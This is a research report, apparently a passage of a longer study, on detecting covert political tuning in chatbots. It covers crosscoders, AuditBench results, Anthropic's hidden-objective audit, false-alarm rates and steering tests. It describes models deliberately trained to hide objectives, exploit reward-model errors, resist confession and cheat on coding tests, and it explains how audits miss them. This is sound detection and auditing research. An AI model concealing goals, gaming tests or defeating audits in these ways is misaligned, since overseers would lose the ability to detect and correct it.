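The main problem is that crosscoder training favors common features shared by both models over rare features found in only one. Suppose a feature for legal language is active on 1% of tokens and reduces the error by one unit in each model. It reduces the total error by an average of 0.02 units per token. A feature for a newly trained political slant might be active on 0.01% of tokens and reduce the error by one unit in the tuned model only, for an average reduction of 0.0001. The legal feature reduces the error 200 times as much, so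 the crosscoder will use its limited capacity for that one. Two unrelated models differ in so many large ways that the crosscoder still learns some of the differences, but narrow fine-tuning may produce only small, rare ones.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to reward the differences directly. They reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared features and used the rest to look for changes. They then added a second error term,

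|Δ − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ(tuned) − dᵢ(earlier))|²,

where Δ is the difference between the two models' activations and the sum leaves out the shared features. A feature can reduce this error only if its direction differs between the models, so even a small, rare change becomes worth representing.

They also made the differences easier to see by collecting answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from each model, and running both models on the resulting text. When they had the fine-tuning data, they included some of it. They report that leaving out this data, which an outside auditor usually won't have, didn't substantively change the results.

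The new version identified the planted change in all ten test models, which had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features identified it in six, and ordinary crosscoders in four or five. A method succeeded on a model if one of its top features matched the planted change and steering that feature affected the model's behavior.

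The example closest to politics was a Llama model that had learned a false claim about the result of a Kansas vote on an abortion amendment. One feature accounted for most of the change, and the words that activated it included "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". With that feature steered upward, the model brought up voters' support for the amendment even when asked something as general as what was on its mind. Steering the original model in the same direction made it accept the false claim too. This is promising for finding the subject of a political change, but a false fact about one vote is much more concentrated than a general preference for one side.

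Training on bad advice changed two features in some of the models, one for harmful advice and one for refusals. Separating changes like these would be useful in a political audit, where training might make a model both friendlier to one party and less willing to discuss the other.

Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between two models on unrelated text. An AI grader tried to infer each model's training from a feature's top passages and two steered answers. It scored about as well as the lens's best published results on false facts, bad advice and secret words, but worse on the preference for cats. The new method is more convenient because the grader didn't need to question the model.

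There is less evidence on false alarms. When the method compared two identical copies of Llama, it produced values of R between 0.492 and 0.506 and found nothing that looked like a real change. That is reassuring, but identical copies have no differences to misinterpret. A harder test would check whether any feature looked political after a harmless update to the model's tone or coding ability. The paper also reports a "false positive" rate of zero across the ten test models, but this rate counts planted changes that the method failed to find, which most auditors would call misses.

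All ten models were trained narrowly, so the results may not hold when political examples are a small part of a large training run. An auditor could try to compensate by using political questions for the 200,000 prompts, though the paper doesn't test this.

### Comparing answers instead

Training a crosscoder is worth the trouble only if it reveals something that reading the answers doesn't. In the tests by Kempf and colleagues, a language model did about as well as a sparse autoencoder at comparing two models' answers. They scored both methods' claims, such as "model A gives harmful advice more often", on five measures:

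| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | When the behavior appears, how often the claim names the right model | Similar |
| Frequency | How often the behavior appears in new answers | Similar |
| Interestingness | How valuable the finding would be if true | Similar |
| Abstraction | Whether the claim concerns general behavior or particular words | Higher for the language model |
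| Acceptance rate | How many claims an AI judge confirms on the original answers | Usually higher for the language model |

A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows how the language model and autoencoder methods differ in abstraction. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one. The language model described the newer version as using tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method detected more vertical bars and hyphens. The language model's kind of description would usually be more useful in a political audit, though the autoencoder method might catch a consistent choice between "estate tax" and "death tax".

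None of the five measures counts the differences that a method misses, and neither method involved examining the suspect model's internals. *AuditBench* includes a more relevant test, in which the auditors' tools include sparse autoencoders.

Reading a model's answers is probably enough to detect a political line that appears openly in them, though the evidence for this is indirect. Two teams examined a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained to give risky financial advice. Kempf and colleagues found the problem from the answers alone, and Kassem and colleagues found it from the features. Qwen's position on Tiananmen is an even clearer case, because anyone can find it by asking one question.

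Feature analysis lets an auditor test what is producing a slant, which reading the model's answers can't do. Once auditors have found the right feature, they can turn it down and check whether the answers change. They can also look for narrow triggers by searching millions of passages for those that activate the feature most strongly, then turning these into test questions. Features might even reveal a position that the model hasn't expressed in any answer, though nobody appears to have shown this for a political position.

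### From screening to confirmation

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using crosscoders to screen for possible differences and then verifying each one by other means. For a suspected political line, the work could go like this:

1. **Screen.** Train a crosscoder on the suspect model and the best available reference. If the reference is an earlier copy, use a version designed for small differences, such as Delta-Crosscoder. Include political text from all sides, in every major language the product serves, and repeat the training with several random starting points. Record the angle between each shared feature's two directions as well as its relative decoder norm.

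2. **Shortlist by label.** Have a language model label the features and flag any that mention a party, government, politician, ideology or policy, whether or not the label sounds harmful. Keep those with neutral labels, since the label for Qwen's CCP feature didn't reveal its slant. Claude wrote the labels, flagged the features and rated the steered answers in the Qwen and Llama study, so a political bias in that one model could have affected every stage. Judges from several developers, or human raters with different politics, would reduce this risk.

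3. **Test by steering.** Turn each shortlisted feature up and down on mirrored questions about left and right, or about rival governments, and do the same with random directions for comparison. Stay within the strengths the feature reaches on ordinary text. Testing 600 features on 30 questions, once in each direction, takes 36,000 answers, which is affordable for a small model. Most features will probably do nothing of political interest.

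4. **Confirm on natural prompts.** Stop steering and ask the kinds of questions that real users ask, with the product's own system prompt in place. Check that the feature is active on these questions and that the suspect's answers differ politically from the reference's. Then remove the feature's contribution and see whether the gap shrinks. If the answers don't differ to begin with, the auditor has found something the model can be pushed into saying, and users may never encounter it.

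## How often audits find a planted political line

When an audit of a commercial chatbot finds no political line, outsiders usually can't tell whether there was none or the auditor missed it, so audits of real products can't show how often auditors miss one. The only direct measure comes from blind tests, in which one group of researchers plants a behavior in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Much of the evidence for probes, model comparisons and feature analysis comes from experiments that weren't blind. Kocher and colleagues, for example, already knew the 52 planted beliefs when they matched words to them. Such experiments can show that a method produces a signal, but not whether an auditor who doesn't know the answer would recognize it.

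### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test with human auditors. One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that grades a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude that the errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them and never reveal why.

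Four teams then investigated the model. Three of them had a representative sample of its training data, and all three worked out the objective and listed the 52 errors. The fourth team had no training data and failed. The data was decisive because a very small part of it described the errors. A team that found those documents could read the full list or prompt the model for all its information on the subject.

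The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the active features and found one for reward-model errors. However, Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well for finding the relevant documents.

The autoencoder was more useful when the researchers started from an example of odd behavior. Searching the data for a recipe with misplaced chocolate returns only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. An auditor with one strangely partisan answer about tariffs could try the same test on the features active during that answer.

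Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams. A real case may also lack documents that explain the behavior.

### A larger test with an AI investigator

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so the test can be repeated thousands of times. Its researchers planted each of 14 behaviors in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. For each behavior, they trained two versions on 40,000 invented documents describing it and two on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. One model in each pair then received milder training against disclosing the behavior, and the other received stronger training.

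In all 13 configurations, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and set its system prompt. In 12 of them, it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behavior, and a run succeeded if another language model judged any of them to be right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

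Auditing by chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool reached 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied text openings without chat formatting, then collected the audited model's continuations. Two similar tools, which had the audited model write a user's messages or continue an answer the helper had begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, so most of the benefit came from trying many different prompts.

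White-box tools did worse overall, and their value depended on how the model had learned its behavior:

| Learned from | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average | Best evidence from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% with text continuations |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% with text continuations |
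| Conversations | Milder | About the same as chat alone (34%) | Modest gains over chat alone |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

The models in the last row were the hardest to audit, and the investigator's success rate on them averaged 22.2% across tools. The weight-difference method showed a similar split, and here too the results for conversations are probably the better guide to political tuning.

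These results are discouraging for interpretability, but they don't cover the comparison a political auditor would most want to make, between the suspect model and an earlier copy of it. The investigator had no earlier copy and no training data in any of the 13 configurations. The white-box tools examined the suspect model alone, and the sparse autoencoder's dictionary came from the original Llama, so it would have had no entry for a concept that the planted training created.

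Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did use the original Llama. They planted known behaviors in nearly 600 copies of it and trained a single add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. They report that the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs on the same 56 models with this add-on, 53% with the next-best method and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. However, the latest version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for the best answer-based tool, which reduces the lead to one point.

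An auditor without the earlier copy would probably get less from the add-on. In two cases, Shenoy and colleagues built it from a model that already had the planted behavior, as an auditor with only the suspect model would have to do. The share of answers describing the behavior fell from 22% to 8% in one case and from 26% to 10% in the other. The add-on also brought out 16 of the 52 behaviors in a Llama reconstruction of Anthropic's hidden-objective model, but the model's answers never mentioned the objective behind them. In a political case, an auditor might learn that a chatbot criticizes a carbon tax and praises a pipeline without learning whose interests both positions serve.

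### The two political behaviors

Two of the 14 behaviors in *AuditBench* are political. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and the other is skepticism toward AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

The best results on AI regulation come from a model that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession:

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behavior |
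|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Answers begun by a helper model | 15 of 16 |
| Text continuations from a helper model's prompts | 15 of 16 |

The sparse autoencoder listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The investigator then asked the model about AI policy until it found that the model's objections to regulation were specific to AI. This is good evidence that a model's internals can lead an auditor to a political line that the auditor had no prior reason to suspect. However, the answer-based tools also led to the line, and 14 and 15 successes out of 16 are too close to show that either kind of tool works better.

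The model was also one of 12 that the researchers used while designing and adjusting their tools. Both political behaviors were in that group, so the tools would probably do somewhat worse on a political line that their designers had never seen. The figures also changed slightly between versions. The *AuditBench* blog post of March 2026 gave about 37% overall and 0% on AI regulation for chat alone.

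The Russian loyalty seems harder to notice in conversation. The blog post lists it among the behaviors that ordinary prompting often fails to elicit. This makes sense because the preference is subtle and confined to policy discussions, so an investigator that never raises sanctions or NATO won't see it. A narrower loyalty could be even harder to find, since Lamerton and Roger detected loyalty to a politician only when the auditor already knew the politician's name.

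*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* provides some further evidence on AI regulation from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Researchers used 200 training examples that were related to the planted behavior but didn't match it. The examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing advanced AI quickly, and the model with planted skepticism of AI regulation picked up this attitude more readily than the original Qwen. An auditor would therefore need only a rough idea of the subject. The researchers tested seven *AuditBench* models, chosen for how clearly they showed their behaviors, and the Russian loyalty wasn't among them. They also didn't establish how often the method misses planted behaviors or raises false alarms.

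### Evidence that led nowhere

The investigator often had useful evidence but still gave the wrong answer. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and traces it to several habits.

When the investigator could use plain text continuation without a helper, it did not do so in two-thirds of runs, and it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the version with a helper reliably brought out.

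Other tools distracted the investigator. In one configuration, it received summaries of conversations that Petri, the automated auditor, had held with the suspect. In runs where it read them, it questioned the suspect only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, its questions tested ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. The summaries made some behaviors easier to identify and others harder. The investigator recognized a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognized a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

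Steering the audited model toward honesty reduced overall success the most, from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up on these confessions. An auditor should therefore be cautious if a steered chatbot says "I secretly support the Conservatives," because that confession may also be false.

The investigator also struggled to turn a correct clue into a specific hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder turned up features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Political clues would be at least as hard to use. A feature for elections might be active because the model favors a candidate, because it has learned to avoid the subject, or because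 the prompt mentioned a vote.

Better investigators may reduce this part of the miss rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and each investigation was short. A human expert in a country's politics would probably have asked about sanctions fairly early.

### Differences from a real political case

No behavior in the benchmark concerns a domestic party, a candidate or a left-right ideology. The results for Russia and AI regulation come closest to measuring how often audits miss a political line, but they cover only one foreign-policy preference and one policy issue. The 58% figure should therefore not be quoted as the chance of catching a chatbot that favors a party such as Labour.

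The test is too easy in some respects. Each model acquired one behavior through narrow training, which tends to leave clearer traces than a few political examples in a large training run. The investigator knew there was something to find. It also had ten guesses, which made success much easier than it would be for a regulator, who can't accuse a company of ten different things and count the audit as a success if one is true. And a developer who knew how an audit worked could train a model to pass it, so the miss rate in a contested case could be higher.

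In other respects the test is too hard. A regulator might have the earlier copy of the model, the training data and several months. It would also know from the start to look for political tuning, so it would not need to consider self-preservation and puzzles, as the investigator did.

A model's existing opinions can be mistaken for planted ones. *AuditBench* didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an investigator could find a genuine problem and still fail because it wasn't the planted one. In a political audit, the same confusion could lead to a false accusation, with the auditor blaming recent tuning for a slant that came from pretraining.

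### Counting false alarms

Since every *AuditBench* model has a planted behavior, the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) included benign models, though it studied harmful fine-tuning, not politics. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models, which some could use to remove safeguards. The researchers built an AI auditor from Claude Sonnet 4 that could read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a safety test and execute code. It then scored the risk from 0 to 10.

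The auditor examined eight harmful models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With scores of 9 and 10 counted as alarms, it caught the harmful models in 56.2% of audits and raised a false alarm in 1% of audits of harmless ones. It caught 23.1% at the same false-alarm rate when it had only the training data, and 1.4% when it could only question the two models. As in Anthropic's test, access to the training data made a large difference.

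The detection rate at 1% false alarms is fragile because 1% is a single false alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five models. When the auditor could not run code, this rate fell from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at 5% false alarms the two versions of the auditor performed almost equally (60.1% and 59.5%). The large drop at 1% suggests that a few high scores for harmless models determined the result there.

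Some of the false alarms reflected real changes in a model's behavior. A model that had learned Kashmiri, a language with little training text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The political equivalent would be an update that improves a chatbot's Hungarian and unintentionally shifts its answers toward views common in Hungarian news. An auditor who called this political tuning would be mistaking a side effect for a deliberate change.

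When covert tuning is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, 10 of which have covert political tuning, and the audit does as well on politics as Egler and colleagues' auditor did on harmful training, catching 56.2% of tuned models and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Both assumptions are guesses. The audit would flag 5.6 of the tuned models (10 × 0.562) and 9.9 of the others (990 × 0.01). Only about 36% of the 15.5 alarms would be right, and the audit would miss 4.4 of the tuned models.

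In general, if a share p of models has been tuned, and the audit flags a share d of tuned models and f of the rest, the chance that an alarm is right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on f, the false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and at that rate only about 10% of alarms would be right. The value of p, the share of models that developers have covertly tuned, is even less certain because no figures exist for it.

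The chance that a model was tuned, given an audit's result, depends heavily on prior evidence. If a leaked document or a sudden change in a chatbot's answers puts that chance at 25% before the audit, an alarm raises it to about 95%. A clean result lowers it only to about 13%, because the audit misses many cases of tuning. Routine screening is therefore a poor basis for accusing anyone, and one clean audit isn't enough to clear a company that was already under suspicion.

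### Adding a second test

Suppose the regulator runs a second audit on every flagged model and acts only if both raise an alarm. If the second has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag 5.6 × 0.562 = 3.2 of the tuned models and 9.9 × 0.01 = 0.1 of the others:

| Audits | Tuned models flagged, of 10 | Other models flagged, of 990 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
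| One | 5.6 | 9.9 | 36% |
| Two, with independent errors | 3.2 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 3.2 | 5.0 | 39% |

The improvement from 36% to 97% is large, but the regulator now misses 6.8 of the 10 tuned models. The improvement also disappears almost entirely if the two audits tend to make the same mistakes, as the last row shows.

Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each model and gave the reports to another copy of the auditor, which could investigate further before assigning a final score. Using only the training data and the two models, this approach caught 49.4% of the harmful fine-tuning with no false alarms. A single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%, also with no false alarms. Repetition helped because audits vary, and in any one of them the auditor may fixate on a misleading example. The test included only five harmless models,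 which is far too few to show that the false-alarm rate is zero.

Repeating an audit doesn't remove an error that every run shares. If a harmless Hungarian update shifts a model's politics, a probe, a crosscoder and a set of test questions could all detect the shift, and three positive results would be hardly more convincing than one. A better second test would try to rule out the innocent explanation, for example by checking whether the shift also appears in harmlessly updated copies of the same model, or whether removing the suspicious training examples makes it go away. A different team should run this test without seeing the first team's conclusion.

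Researchers could estimate these error rates much better with about 400 test models. To show with 95% confidence that a political audit's false-alarm rate is below 1%, they would need to audit about 300 harmless models without a false alarm. Testing another 100 models with planted political lines would measure the detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. The planted lines should favor a range of parties and governments, on both left and right, and some should make up only a small part of a larger training run. Training one of the 8-billion-parameter test models for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* took about two hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so 400 similar models would take around 830 hours on the same chip. The harmless models would need the most thought, because they should include updates likely to shift a model's politics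 by accident, such as new languages, recent news and a friendlier tone.

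## From a detected difference to a finding against a developer

Even if two independent audits agree that a chatbot's politics changed between releases, an auditor who wants to accuse the developer still has to show that the internal change produces the slanted answers, that a particular training step caused the change, and that someone at the company intended it. Experiments can help show the first two, but evidence of intent has to come from records and people.

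### Testing whether a direction causes the slant

A probe or crosscoder gives the auditor a suspected direction, v, in the model's activations. To test it, the auditor changes the activations while the model answers:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the direction and a negative α weakens it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a causality test for probes, because a consistent change in the answers is evidence that the direction influences them. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which a standard type of steering vector had the opposite of the intended effect on 30% to 50% of inputs. An auditor should therefore report how many answers moved in each direction as well as the average change.

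Removing the direction is a better test of what users receive. Setting its score to zero could introduce a new slant, since zero on a partisan scale doesn't mean neutral. It is safer to reset the score to m, the reference model's average on the same prompts:

h′ = h − (h · v − m)v,

where v has length 1. If the direction produces the slant, this should bring the suspect's answers closer to the reference model's.

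The auditor then repeats the test with random directions of the same size, with other meaningful directions, and on non-political prompts. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show why random directions aren't enough. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense, and compared the effect with that of copying in activations from a run where the model was doing the task properly. The right vector produced 54% of this reference effect. Of two other vectors of the same length, one built for a different task did slightly better than the right one, and a random one produced only 18%. A comparison with the random vector alone would therefore have made the right vector look specific to the task. In a Llama model steered to translate English into Spanish, only the right vector had much effect.

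| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Removing the direction shrinks the gap between the models, and the comparison directions don't | The direction produces part of the slant |
| Strengthening it slants the answers, but removing it changes nothing | The model can be pushed that way, but its ordinary answers don't depend on it |
| Other directions of the same size do as much | The test is mostly disrupting the model |
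| Non-political answers change just as much | The direction probably concerns style or tone |

#### Why strong steering misleads

A large enough steering vector can produce answers that the model would never give on its own. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical change in activations when the model does the task naturally. At natural size, they had less than 2% of the reference effect. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports steering ordinary instruction-tuned models toward a chosen ideology in several languages, so the ability to steer a model politically is no evidence that anyone tuned it politically.

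Tam gives a political example from Llama 3.1 8B. She identified five features with recognizable policy content, none of which was active in the finished assistant on any of her 84 prompts. She then forced some of them on. At the highest strength, a feature for attacks on President Biden raised the partisan score by 1.46, almost nine times the gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets. With that feature on, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the assistant still gave a balanced description. The score rose equally in both models because the increase is the steering strength α multiplied by the overlap between the feature's direction and the partisan direction. An auditor who reported only the score would have claimed a large partisan effect in an assistant whose answers remained balanced.

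The auditor can check that an intervention keeps activations within the model's normal range. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, about the same as the natural variation between examples (0.90 to 1.11). An equally large disturbance one token later had a very different effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

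A large difference in activations can't substitute for these tests. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how well steering worked.

### Harmless-looking data can shift a model's politics

Even if an auditor proves that a training step caused a slant, the developer may not have intended it. This possibility is the biggest obstacle to inferring intent from a model, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provides the main evidence for it.

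The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and answered each one from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. The answers were dry, defensible and confined to economics. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stressed that taxes on capital harm investment, while the left-leaning answer stressed how concentrated wealth is. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then tested the copies on 500 prompts about other topics, from criminal justice to technology habits. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

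Their first measure, breadth, is the range of topics on which the tuned model's average score differs significantly from the original's. For each prompt p, the shift is

Δ(p) = average score of the tuned model − average score of the original.

The second measure, amplification, is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than prompting can. For this comparison, the original model's system prompt contained five of the training examples and an instruction to continue with the same style and values on every topic.

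| Training data | Examples | Average shift on ten other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

Both economics sets shifted the answers significantly on all ten topics. The largest shift was on criminal justice, where the right-leaning set moved the score by −0.32 (95% confidence interval −0.42 to −0.22). Scores on questions about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely moved. The sets in the last three rows matter most for an audit because a company might buy similar data for ordinary reasons. The finance answers covered topics such as portfolio allocation and pricing, and the workplace answers covered hiring and performance reviews.

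The judge also rated 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers to eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", as extreme, compared with none of the original model's. The interval is wide (7% to 48%). The left-leaning economics model almost never gave extreme answers to these questions, but it did become more open to political violence on prompts that invited the subject.

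The amplification results differed by political direction. Five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved answers on criminal justice to the left (+0.19), about as much as fine-tuning did. Five right-leaning examples also moved them slightly to the left (+0.11), while fine-tuning moved them well to the right (−0.31).

The basic finding doesn't depend on the GPT-4.1 judge, since multiple-choice tests showed the same pattern. It is less clear how far the finding applies to commercial chatbots. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, but the right-leaning model remained significantly shifted on only two of the ten topics. A large commercial training run would dilute such data far more. The shifts were also smaller in Google's Gemma 3 12B, where the balanced economics set moved the judged scores slightly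 further right than the right-leaning set did (−0.06 against −0.04).

The politics of the training data can therefore be a poor guide to the politics of the resulting model. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen to prefer sports teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their political answers substantially, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. He suggests that the models may partly have learned to express opinions at all, or become less coherent.

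A developer can thus produce a political slant by accident when training a chatbot to give finance or workplace advice, and a dishonest developer can use the same data on purpose and, if challenged, show the auditor 62 unobjectionable answers about business. An auditor who screened those answers one by one for political content would probably find nothing. Neither the slant nor the harmless-looking data shows whether the developer intended the slant, so the auditor has to find out what people at the company knew when they chose the data and when they released the model.

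Prompting a model with a few training examples takes little compute and can preview the effect of fine-tuning. A company that does this may leave logs. If they show that it previewed several datasets for their political effect and picked the most slanted, that is strong evidence of intent. A preview that showed no slant makes an innocent mistake more believable, though it doesn't prove good faith, because prompting with the right-leaning economics examples gave little warning of what fine-tuning would do.

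### Rival explanations and the records that separate them

Tam notes that a slant in a model's answers could come from the raters' preferences, the pretraining data or the alignment process itself, and that the answers don't show which. A developer accused of covert tuning is likely to offer a more specific explanation, and an auditor can check its predictions.

| Explanation | What the auditor should find if it is true | Most useful records |
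|---|---|---|
| Data composition | The slant shrinks when the developer removes or rebalances the data, and nobody chose the data for its politics | Training data, purchase requests and selection notes |
| Legal compliance | The change follows the law's subject, territory and starting date | Legal advice and instructions that cite the rule |
| Disclosed neutrality policy | The company published the policy first, and the change applies it equally to all sides | Dated policy and instructions to raters |
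| Correction of an earlier slant | The earlier copy leaned the other way, and the new one sits closer to the middle | Old test results, bug reports and dated checkpoints |

Legal compliance can explain why a company changed its model, but it doesn't mean that the change was accidental or that the company disclosed it. A Chinese developer following the rules on "core socialist values" is still training its model to take a political line. The auditor should record the legal reason and separately check what the developer told users.

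An auditor can easily mistake the correction of an existing slant for a new one. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.54, slightly left of the scale's midpoint, on economics questions that Graham and colleagues had kept out of training. Training on balanced answers moved it to 0.50. An auditor who looked only at the difference between the two models would report a shift to the right, which is true but misleading. The report should also give both models' scores and the standard of neutrality used.

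An auditor should compare a company's neutrality policy with what it told its raters, because a company can publicly promise balance while instructing raters to look for only one side's bias. Written instructions are good evidence of intent, but they don't show any effect on the model. xAI's instructions to its data workers about "woke ideology" have this limit. Retraining can show that certain data caused a slant, but not why anyone chose those data. To prove covert tuning, an auditor needs a document or witness linking the political purpose to the training step that caused the slant.

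Run logs and dated checkpoints help connect a model's slant to the developer's actions. The logs record which data went into each run and who approved it, and auditors can test the checkpoints to see whether the slant appeared before or after that run. If the slant predates an incriminating message, the message can't explain how it began. The logs may also show that someone measured the slant before release, which is often easier to prove than a political motive.

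Staff can supply context that documents lack, such as whether "fix the tone on immigration" meant removing insults or changing the policy view. But they may have a grievance or fear losing their jobs, so auditors should interview them separately and compare their accounts with dated records. An auditor's power to obtain testimony and records depends on the country and the law being used. A company that deleted its logs after learning of the audit deserves much more suspicion than one that never kept them, though missing records don't prove guilt in either case.

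### Guarding against a partisan audit

An auditor who wants to find bias against one party can try many measures and publish only those that show it. If the auditor tests 20 independent measures on an unchanged model at a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Fixing the tests in advance prevents auditors from choosing results to fit a conclusion. Terry registered his nine questions beforehand, and the results contradicted his hypothesis. Someone who reported only some of the answers could have called the same models conservative or liberal. Both models supported gun rights more than the original did, which looks conservative, and both supported abortion, which looks liberal. A political audit should register its questions, reference model, scoring rules and threshold for a finding before anyone sees an answer. Auditors can still follow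 up on surprises, but they should label that work as exploratory.

The questions should also come in pairs that differ only in which side they concern. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) does something similar with its political system prompts, which share a template, a range of lengths and a style across ideological directions. It also uses a neutral prompt of matched length to check that length isn't affecting the results. Real parties have different records, however, so an accurate answer about one may be harsher than an accurate answer about the other. Including some invented candidates with identical records helps to distinguish favoritism from accurate descriptions of different records.

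Judges shouldn't know which model or release wrote an answer. Where the content allows, the auditor can also swap the party names in half of the answers to check whether judges are reacting to the name. Human judges should include supporters of the main opposing parties, and the auditor should report each group's scores separately. If both groups see a tilt toward the same party, the finding is much harder to dismiss. Any language models used as judges should come from several developers, and the audit should include some tests that need no judge, such as multiple-choice questions.

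Finally, a second team should repeat the work with the same models but its own questions, before seeing the first team's results. The second team should have separate funding and preferably different political sympathies.

### A worked case

Fennick is an invented company whose chatbot is popular in a country with a governing party and one main opposition party. In March, Fennick replaces release 6 with release 7, and users complain that the chatbot has become friendlier to the government. The regulator, which can demand checkpoints and records, opens an audit.

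The auditors register 400 mirrored questions and a threshold of 10 percentage points. Blinded judges from both parties mark whether each answer favors the government, the opposition or neither. Release 6 favors the government in 21% of answers and the opposition in 20%, a net lean of 1 point. Release 7 favors the government in 38% and the opposition in 14%, a net lean of 24 points. The net lean increases by 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 32. Answers comparing rival football clubs and phone brands show no such change.

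An identity test detects no mismatch between the public chatbot and the audited weights running with the declared system prompt. The chatbot's answers to the same 400 questions, sent through ordinary accounts, show a lean of 20 points.

The auditors find a direction inside the model that separates the two releases on political text. Resetting it to release 6's average level cuts the lean from 24 points to 10 and barely changes non-political answers. Changes of the same size along twenty random directions leave the lean between 22 and 26 points, and changes along five directions for traits such as formality leave it between 19 and 25.

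Fennick trained release 7 in three stages. The lean was 2 points after the first stage, 22 after the second and 24 after the third. The second stage included 3,000 questions and answers that a contractor had adapted from government leaflets, covering pensions, permits and school places. None of the questions or answers mentioned a party. When Fennick repeated the training without them, under supervision, the lean was 5 points. A second team using its own questions also found that this dataset caused most of the change.

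**Intent.** The purchase request for the data cites complaints about wrong pension answers, and no instruction to raters mentions either party. But in February, a month before release, an internal test found a 20-point lean toward the government. A manager replied, "Ship it, revisit in summer." Fennick did not tell users about the lean. One engineer says the manager spoke at a meeting about wanting to please a ministry that was negotiating a contract with the company. Another employee at the meeting does not remember the remark, and no document mentions it.

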